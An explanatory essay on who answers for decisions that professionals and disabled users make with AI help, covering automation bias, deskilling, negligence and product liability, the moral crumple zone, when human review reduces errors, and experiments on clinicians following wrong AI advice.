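# Accountability when human decisions rely on AI as a cognitive prosthesis

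## What it means to rely on AI as a cognitive prosthesis

An assisted decision is one that a person is formally responsible for but that rests partly on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a doctor signs a diagnosis that software suggested, or an official signs a refusal that a scoring program recommended. People have always relied on instruments and other people's expertise in this way. But AI systems now do some of the work that used to show a person was fit to sign, such as recognising what is in an image or finding the law that applies, and it has become less obvious who should answer for a wrong decision.

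Three invented cases serve as examples. In the first, a radiologist reads a chest scan with software that outlines suspicious spots. The software outlines nothing, and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. A year later, a second scan shows a tumour that was already visible on the first scan.

A lawyer has a chatbot draft a motion (a formal request to a court), reads it for style, signs it and files it. Two of the court judgments it cites do not exist.

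Before a guest arrives, a blind woman who rents out a room points her phone's camera at it, and an app describes a tidy bedroom with a clear floor. She hands over the key, and the guest steps on broken glass that the description left out.

An AI system is a cognitive prosthesis when it supplies an ability that the user lacks or has lost, so the user cannot fully check its output unaided. A decision aid supports an ability the user already has, so the user could check the output. The radiologist could have read the scan without the software, and the lawyer could have looked up the judgments, probably in under an hour, but the landlady cannot see the room. "Unaided" means without AI or someone else's skill, so a lawyer using a law library is still unaided. The test concerns ability rather than effort, so a lawyer with ten minutes to the deadline is still using a decision aid, but using it badly.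 The distinction is also a matter of degree, since the landlady can sweep the floor with her cane and feel whether the bed is made, but cannot safely search for glass by hand.

A thought experiment in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, by Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, shows why checking matters so much. You must decide whether to take an animal home as a pet, but you cannot see it or even a picture of it. An AI system with a high reported success rate examines a photograph and gives you the probability that the animal is a dog. Every wolf picture its developers used had snow in it, so the system recognises wolves by the snow behind them, but you don't know this. Someone who could see the photograph might notice a wolf on a lawn. You have only the success rate, which holds only for pictures composed like the original ones. A person who relies on a prosthesis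 cannot judge the particular answer, so they have to judge the tool by who tested it and on what.

### One tool, two kinds of reliance

Both kinds of reliance are now ordinary at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of physicians had built at least one use of AI into their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% measures "awareness or use" and includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Most of the use was for reading and paperwork, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 17% using it to assist with diagnosis. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians said they used AI daily. For lawyers, *83% of Lawyers Use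 AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) bases its figure on a survey of more than 700.

These figures cannot separate aids from prostheses, because the same product can be either. One example is OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied its use by about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners between January 2024 and June 2026. They found that clinicians often turned to it in areas where they had no specific expertise, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the same study, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty. A cardiologist who asks about a common heart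 drug is using a decision aid, but one who asks how to treat a rare skin disease is closer to using a prosthesis.

Using AI for questions outside one's specialty is closer to relying on a prosthesis, but perhaps not fully, because the questions are still medical and a doctor can read the studies behind an answer. Emergency medicine had the highest share of these questions, as one would expect of a specialty whose patients arrive with every kind of complaint. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. It is decent evidence that the same doctor can use AI as both an aid and a prosthesis in one working day, but it does not show how often those doctors were unable to check the answers.

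Whether a translation program is a cognitive prosthesis depends on how well its user knows the languages. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), describe a person who knows a little of both languages and works interactively with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting output that makes no sense. Together they do better than either would alone. For someone who knows only one of the languages, the same program is a prosthesis.

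The user can change too. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external element that improves a person's cognition in such a way that all of the benefit, or more than all of it, disappears when the element does. The words "more than" allow for atrophy of the person's own skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 tumours alone and 88 with software. If the software goes down and the radiologist finds 80 again, only the benefit has been lost. If the radiologist now finds only 70, the loss is 18, ten more than the software added. The radiologist used to see those ten tumours unaided and no longer does, so if the software misses one of them, nobody catches it. For that part of the job, the software has become a prosthesis, possibly without anyone noticing.

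Losing an unaided ability through regular use of a tool is usually called deskilling. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that current students and residents would lose skills, and 28% were that concerned about their own. The survey measured opinions rather than actual skill loss, and Bloomberg Law interprets its own survey of lawyers as a sign that AI is not eroding skills. Trainees are a somewhat different case because people who learn the job with AI may never acquire the skills that older colleagues could lose. According to Nonalgorithmic, physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

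### Automation bias

People who can check an AI's output do not always do so. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the lawyer did with the invented judgments. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as the radiologist did when the software outlined nothing. Omission errors are easier to overlook because there is no bad suggestion to point to afterwards.

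The French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026) argues that clinicians often consult AI exactly where its answer is hardest to check, and that this raises the risk of automation bias. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on what counts as relying too much on a tool. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 times in 100, and its user cannot tell which five answers are wrong. A user who always follows the tool will make five errors per hundred. One who overrules it one time in ten, at random, will make about 14, because nearly all of the overruled answers were correct. This user should therefore follow the tool every time, and will still make mistakes that look to an observer exactly like automation bias. Relying too much on a decision aid means ignoring what one's own judgment could have revealed. Someone using a prosthesis lacks that judgment, so relying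 too much has to mean something else, such as using a tool nobody has tested or, for a blind user, failing to ask a sighted neighbour when there might be glass on the floor.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "cognitive prosthesis" began in brain-injury rehabilitation. From the 1980s, clinicians built computer systems to help people with impaired memory or planning after an accident or stroke. *Assistive technology for cognitive rehabilitation* (LoPresti, Mihailidis and Kirsch, 2004) reviewed nearly twenty years of this work. In 1987, Kirsch and colleagues had defined such systems as compensatory strategies that alter the patient's environment and are directed to the person's functional skills. Cole (1999), in the first survey of the field, used a stricter definition that distinguished cognitive prostheses from electronic aids and conventional software. As LoPresti and colleagues report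 it, Cole's definition requires a cognitive prosthesis to use computer technology, be specifically for rehabilitation, directly assist with everyday activities and be highly customisable. A general-purpose chatbot would not meet this definition because it is not specifically for rehabilitation.

The systems were modest. One patient, a 54-year-old woman four years past her injury, received a text editor and home finance software that her clinicians had adapted to her strengths and weaknesses. She learned the programs in three half-hour sessions and could then use them reliably on her own. Cole, Dehdashti and colleagues reported a significant gain in everyday function in three brain-injury patients within a short time. Case studies this small cannot establish how often the approach works, but they do show that its purpose was to let people run their own lives. When the software failed, the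 consequences would have fallen mostly on the person using it.

LoPresti and colleagues also describe devices ranging from an alarm that reminds a person to take a medicine to a more elaborate device that guides the person through recognising the medicine, measuring the dose and drinking enough water with it. This range fits the test of checking rather well, because someone who needs only the alarm will notice if it goes off for the wrong pill, while someone who needs the full guidance may not.

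Rehabilitation specialists used "cognitive orthosis" and "cognitive prosthesis" more or less interchangeably, but AI researchers distinguished them. Neufeld, Callele and colleagues, in *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, credit Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes with proposing that AI be seen as a partnership that amplifies human intellect rather than replacing it. Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Orthoses*, explain in a note that an orthosis, such as eyeglasses, corrects or amplifies a capability a person already has, while a prosthesis replaces a missing one. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, instead distinguishes them by how the system works. A prosthetic system does the whole task by itself and is meant to supplant the person, while an orthotic one collaborates with the person during the task. Nirenburg therefore counts Google Translate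 as prosthetic even when a skilled translator corrects the result afterwards.

Ford and colleagues' version is more useful for questions of accountability because it focuses on the person. A skilled translator correcting machine output can catch its errors, however the machine is designed. But a person who lacks an ability may still be able to check some of the AI's work. Someone with dyslexia who has AI write a letter, for example, can have a computer read it aloud and judge whether it says what they meant, though not whether the spelling is right.

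General-purpose AI is now used for the same purposes as the old rehabilitation software. *Transforming Perceptions* (2025), a review of generative AI for people with cognitive disabilities, proposes it as a "cognitive copilot" that could help with budgeting and scheduling, or suggest how to respond to another person's anger or mockery. A user who cannot read tone of voice has little way to tell whether such advice is right, yet disability law may require an employer to allow the tool.

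In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument, that a mind can extend beyond the brain. As Hernández-Orallo and Vold summarise it, a process is cognitive because of the job it does, not the material it runs on, so if a notebook does the job of memory, we should treat it as we would treat memory. The notebook must be reliable, easy to access and a constant in the person's life. This is a strong thesis because it makes the notebook part of the thinking, not merely a cause of it. The argument is weakest for the most novel kinds of AI, because it relies on a likeness between processes inside and outside the brain, and a tool that does what no brain could do has no counterpart inside it. Other philosophers have therefore defended extended cognition on different grounds.

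If a tool is part of my mind, its mistake looks like my mistake. Hernández-Orallo and Vold draw roughly this conclusion, writing that extended humans "would plausibly remain responsible" and that the developer's responsibility may be diluted. But this doesn't follow automatically, since people forgive me for honestly misremembering even though my memory is certainly part of my mind.

### Accountability, blame and liability

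"Responsible" here can mean accountable, morally responsible or legally liable. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to accept the consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, which on most accounts requires some control over what one did and some knowledge of it, or at least no good excuse for not knowing. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay compensation or bear a penalty. One often applies without another. A hospital can be liable for a nurse's mistake although nobody who runs it deserves blame. If the other side spots the invented judgments before the court rules, the lawyer is blameworthy and may face discipline, but the client may have lost nothing that a court would compensate.

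That last point follows from the structure of negligence, the part of the law that deals with careless harm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the person suing must prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. A radiologist plainly owes one to the patient.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care.
- **Causation:** the breach brought about the harm. If the tumour was already untreatable at the first scan, the claim will probably fail here.
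- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises.

Most of the difficulty with AI lies in deciding whether a professional breached the duty of care. The standard is the conduct of a reasonably competent member of the profession, so a radiologist who misses a tumour that most competent radiologists would also have missed has not breached it. The standard also changes as professional practice changes, so courts may come to consider how widely AI is used, both when a doctor follows it without checking and when a doctor refuses to use it.

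American courts generally compare a person with a physical disability to a reasonably careful person with the same disability, so a court would ask what a careful blind host does before a guest arrives when judging the landlady. A radiologist who has become worse at reading scans after years with the software can expect no such allowance. She may depend on AI as much as the landlady does, but she holds herself out as competent to read scans.

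All of this concerns professional liability, a practitioner's duty to compensate for harm caused by work below the standard of care. Product liability is a maker's duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant must prove a defect, for example in the product's design or warnings, but in many legal systems need not prove that the maker was careless. One wrong answer is not enough to prove a defect. A wolf detector that works by looking for snow could well be defective, while software that misses one tumour in twenty, and comes with a warning about that miss rate, may not be.

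The same injury can support both claims or neither. If the radiologist did what a competent colleague would have done, and the software was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect, the patient gets no compensation. Doctors are uneasy about their own position. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, they ranked clear liability frameworks first.

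## Arguments about who should answer for an assisted decision

Scholars disagree about who should be liable for a decision made with the help of AI. Some would hold the user responsible because the user made the decision. Others would hold the company that made the AI, or the institution that bought it, responsible because that party can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. A third group would divide responsibility according to how much control each party had.

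### The user who decides

The case for holding the user responsible starts from how the law treats other tools. If a doctor misreads a gauge and injects too much of a drug, the patient sues the doctor, and the gauge's maker is liable only if the gauge was faulty. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that the same should apply to AI that makes recommendations. If liability moved to manufacturers, professionals could shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer" and would have less reason to check its output. This argument applies easily to the lawyer who filed the invented judgments.

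The main reply is that a signature does not prove control. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept that a person may legitimately answer for a final decision, but only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. The lawyer had all four. The philosopher David Danks, in the University of Virginia's *Q&A* (2026), sees signs of a future in which radiologists must sign off on every AI diagnosis without time to second-guess it. He says this would solve the accountability problem only by making humans "the perpetual scapegoats". A hospital that allows thirty seconds for a reading that properly takes five minutes has largely decided how many errors will get through.

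### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. The controls also didn't show either pilot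 what the other was doing. The official French report cited training and system feedback as well as the crew's responses. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, and CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model.

Certification rules make this outcome more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can be found to have failed. Something similar could happen to a doctor using diagnostic software that comes with instructions to verify every result.

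The pilots did make fatal errors, and Elish does not deny it. Not every accident follows this pattern, however. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because a software error made the display report a failed dose, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the facts emerged slowly and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. If that is why the technicians escaped blame, the people most exposed to unfair blame are those who look able to check but in practice cannot, like the hurried radiologist.

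Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person, and the article deals with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Crootof and colleagues describe a case with official consequences, the 2017 collision in which the destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The helmsmen had transferred steering control between stations without realising it, because the on-screen notice was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. After the Boeing 737 Max crashes, early blame also fell on the pilots, but investigators later found a design flaw and established that Boeing had misled its regulator. So blame can shift from operators to the manufacturer, at least when someone has the power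 to investigate the manufacturer.

### Errors that care would not prevent

If the radiologist had plenty of time, negligence law would ask whether more care would have prevented the harm. Selbst argues that with AI there is often no good answer. Some systems copy an ability people have, such as recognising a bus, so anyone watching can see when they go wrong. More often, the system looks for patterns that people cannot find. When it recommends a treatment tailored to one patient, the doctor cannot test the recommendation against general medical statistics, because the system is meant to depart from them. If the patient gets worse, nobody knows whether another treatment would have worked better.

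A defendant in a negligence case is liable only for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen. AI errors are foreseeable in a formal sense, because everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong and that wrong diagnoses injure patients. But the doctor cannot foresee which diagnosis will be wrong, and no amount of care in using the tool would reveal it. Selbst therefore treats these errors as functionally unforeseeable. If the decision to use the tool was reasonable, a court can either hold the doctor strictly liable (liable without fault) for every AI error or leave the patient without compensation. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability.

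AI could make medicine safer but leave fewer injured patients with compensation. In a hypothetical example, misdiagnosis injures 100 patients without AI, and 40 of them can prove negligence. With AI, it injures 60, and none of them can. Someone who cares mainly about preventing accidents may welcome AI in this case, while someone who cares about redress for the injured may not.

The gap can narrow when people learn more about a tool. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that was designed to show doctors how it used each piece of information. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients sought help sooner and got emergency treatment, but a doctor could see that it made no medical sense, and failing to overrule the model might well be negligent. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not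 have known what to think. Experience with a tool helps too. Staff at Duke University's hospitals developed new intuitions about an AI system for detecting sepsis as they used it over time.

### The maker or institution that can reduce the risk

If users often cannot prevent an error by taking care, it makes sense to look for someone who can. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that liability should rest with the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the least expense. Htin applies this to AI developers in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, arguing that making a model understandable once costs less than having every user compensate for its obscurity. Suppose a developer could add a reliable warning on doubtful results for $2 million, and that without it 1,000 hospitals would each spend $20,000 a year on extra checks, a total of $20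 million a year. Having to pay for the errors would give the developer a reason to add the warning.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) adds that makers control most of the choices that determine whether an AI product is safe, from selecting the data to testing the result, yet can often avoid paying damages, for example by limiting liability in their contracts or pointing to the user's own error. If the landlady had cut her own foot and sued the app's maker, the maker would argue that she should have checked the floor. In most American states, her share of the fault would reduce her compensation, and in the minority that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault on her part would defeat the claim. Requiring users to supervise a product they cannot understand therefore gives its maker a defence.

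One argument against holding developers responsible is that they cannot foresee or control everything users do. Htin warns that making them pay for every downstream misuse would make innovation more expensive and could stifle open-source development. Developers also cannot make a hospital allow more than thirty seconds to review a scan. The user may even be the party who can prevent an error most easily, since a lawyer can look up two citations in minutes, while it may be impossible for any developer to build a chatbot that never invents one.

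Htin would keep negligence but specify each party's duties. The institution would have to arrange the work so that a person could really oversee the AI, and train staff for its failures. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised technical standard. Both would have to monitor the system in use. This division of duties is sensible, but it depends on good standards, because a developer can document every step of a risk-management process and still sell a tool that nobody can check.

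### Sharing responsibility by control

Htin's scheme already shares responsibility, and some writers make sharing the principle. The best argument for this is that control over an assisted decision is shared. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish objects that this responsibility stayed with the pilot while control spread to software and its designers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should assign responsibility according to how the human and the AI are set up to work together. On this view, a radiologist who may reject any result and has time to do so should carry more of the responsibility than one who may only press "approve".

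The usual objection to sharing responsibility among many people is that each can point to the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". An injured patient would have to find out how the hospital set its staffing levels and how the developer tested its software, but the hospital and the developer hold those records. The law partly remedies this by letting the patient collect the full sum from any one of the responsible parties and leaving them to divide it. This helps with compensation but does not settle who deserves the blame.

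BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* describes the work of Noh, a researcher who would include AI agents among those who share the duty to put things right. That seems a mistake if the aim is accountability. An AI system might help to correct an error, but it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, so nobody would bear the share of liability assigned to it.

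### What a human reviewer is for

All three positions leave room for a human reviewer but leave the reviewer's role undefined. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles. A reviewer may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or be the one who answers for it. The reviewer may also be there to slow the system down, link it to its users, preserve a job, or merely show that somebody did something about the risk. An official may explain a refusal well to the applicant without making the decision more accurate. Problems arise when a rule requires a reviewer to correct errors but the reviewer's real function is to take the blame.

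Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a human had reviewed. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed, because the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways.

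Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that review is the right remedy. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can reliably oversee an algorithm, which most research contradicts. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an agency can get around that by having someone click a button. Stronger policies let officials overrule the algorithm, but people tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

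Green's second objection is that review requirements make bad systems look acceptable. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation. Green would instead require an agency to show in writing, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve.

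This is a strong case against assuming that review works, but a weaker one against review itself. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer, unlike the lawyer, has no right answer to look up. Green also mentions an exception among predictions, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of the tool's errors.

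### When review reduces errors

How good a reviewer has to be depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review removes *c·e* errors per case and adds *f·(1 − e)* new ones, so it lowers the total only if:

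*c·e > f·(1 − e)*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors without review | AI errors left after review | Errors the reviewer adds | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 0 | about 20 | about 20 |

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, this reviewer has to catch at least 38% of its errors to do as much good as harm. If it is wrong 1% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good, because they wrongly change more correct answers than there are errors to fix. The same reviewer can therefore be useful when a hospital buys its software and harmful after a few upgrades make the software more accurate. Almost any review would have helped with a tool as bad as Michigan's, but switching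 the tool off would have helped more.

In practice the two rates are linked, because a more suspicious reviewer will usually catch more errors and also overrule more correct answers. Telling reviewers to disagree more often can therefore make decisions worse. Even a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a tool that is right 99% of the time, yet Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the human review is not real. A better test is to slip known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer catches. In experiments that did this, catch rates varied a great deal with the task and the reviewer.

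Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, which they rarely are. Suppose an uncorrected AI error costs a patient $10,000 and a false override costs $1,000, perhaps for an unnecessary second scan. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer who catches only 30% of errors prevents 15 AI errors, saving $150,000, and adds 19 false overrides, costing $19,000. The review therefore reduces harm by $131,000, or $131 a case, even though it adds four errors overall.

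Whether the reviewer should then check each case depends on what checking costs. American judges have a rule of thumb for this, the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Since a check prevents only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent. If a check would prevent $131 of expected harm, it is worth making at a cost of $40 but not $200. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and in malpractice cases they have traditionally looked to what competent professionals do. Many philosophers of law also reject the idea that fairness to an injured person depends only on cost. Still, the formula shows when a duty to check would be pointless.

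### When the user cannot check

If a user's catch rate is zero, every override is a mistake. With the figures above, review by such a user would cause $19 of harm per case even if the review were free. Overruling yes-or-no answers at random helps only if the tool is wrong more than half the time.

Htin makes a similar point about AI that finds patterns humans cannot see, where the burden of verifying a result "effectively approaches infinity". It may be simpler to say that checking would not prevent any harm. In both cases, the user has no duty under the Hand formula to check the particular answer, and a law requiring such checks would only ensure that someone could be blamed.

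The user can still have duties before that point. Selbst argues that in such cases the question has to be whether it was reasonable to use the AI in the first place. For the landlady, that depends on how well the app detects hazards on a floor and whether someone else could have looked. If there is a 1% chance that the app has missed something that would cause a $3,000 injury, the expected harm is $30. A sighted neighbour who would spot the hazard nine times in ten would prevent $27 of that harm on average, so the landlady should ask the neighbour if doing so takes less than $27 worth of her time and trouble. If she knows that the last guest broke a glass, the chance of a missed hazard is much higher and she should almost certainly ask.

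If none of the radiologist's colleagues could have seen the tumour either, a court can only examine how the hospital chose the software and how the developer built and tested it. If most of them would have seen it, the court still holds her to the skill she has lost. Selbst calls such cases "pockets of strict liability" within negligence law, where a person must meet a standard beyond their ability.

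Selbst lists disabled people among those caught in these pockets. The landlady is mostly outside them because the law allows for physical disability, but American courts generally make no such allowance for an adult's cognitive disability. If a man with a brain injury relies on an AI system to remind him to turn off the stove, and it fails, a court would judge him as if his memory were intact.

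## Experiments on how often people accept wrong AI advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how many of a machine's errors people catch. In the basic experiment, people make decisions for which the experimenter knows the right answer. They get correct advice on some decisions, wrong advice on others and, in the better designs, no advice on the rest. Researchers then compare how often people are right in each case to measure how much they rely on the advice.

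*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* used all three conditions. Clinicians chose treatments for depression, and a choice was correct if it agreed with the experts' choice. They scored 35.7% with no advice, 38.4% with correct advice and 29.9% with wrong advice. Of the 8.5 percentage points between correct and wrong advice, 5.8 are harm from the wrong advice and 2.7 are a benefit from the correct advice, which was small enough to be due to chance.

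The comparison with no advice matters most for accountability, because a claimant in negligence has to prove that the breach caused the harm, and a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made this comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients about difficult cases. In about half, chosen at random, the doctor could see an AI assistant's suggestions. In the rest, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

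So roughly 70% of the apparent cases of following the AI would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or considerably larger. The assistant also raised the chance that the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

### From the cockpit to the mammogram

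The early experiments were about flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others, describes one in which 80 students did a simplified flight task. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction for six and a wrong one for another six.

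Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, catching only about 35%, even though checking the gauges would have shown that each one was wrong. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the students ignored information they could easily have seen.

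Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the other 12. If students behaved the same way at any error rate, the aid would stop improving their overall results once it was wrong or silent on about one event in five.

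In a further experiment with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the professional pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire without other signs.

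In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with a suggested grade beside each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

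These numbers combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the radiologists only believed they were using a real AI system. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave them reason to trust it.

Experience gave more protection against wrong AI advice in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

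How often people accept wrong AI advice affects how we judge the radiologist who reported a scan as clear because the software outlined nothing. If most competent colleagues would also have trusted the software, it is harder to argue that she fell below the standard of care, even if the tumour was easy to see.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Doctors can choose whether to consult a chatbot, and it gives reasons for its answers in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use chatbots would still follow wrong advice from them. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

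Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented patients. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without planted errors. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the vignettes.

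The outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for identifying the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis, and for suitable next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

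The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the harm from errors that physicians read. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so if the average covers all six vignettes and the sound recommendations did no harm, the loss on the three vignettes with flawed recommendations was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled the rest.

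But the trial had no group working without AI. The error-free recommendations may have raised the first group's score, so the 14-point difference does not measure the harm from wrong advice compared with working alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training made any difference. The training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried a different remedy.

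### Wrong advice from a person

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter will also do worse than one who reads an accurate letter. Automation bias refers to a tendency to trust machines too much, but Qazi and colleagues did not compare a machine with any other source of information.

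Researchers could settle the matter by adding groups that received the same recommendations, some with the same errors, but believed a human colleague had written them. If errors lowered scores by 14 points in these groups too, the problem would be wrong information in general. If errors lowered scores by only five points, the other nine would be due to believing the advice came from an AI.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run a similar experiment with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whether or not it was labelled as AI. That supports the objection, at least for advice about X-rays. A chatbot that argues for its answer at length might be more persuasive than a colleague's note, but a fair test would have to attribute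 the same text to both.

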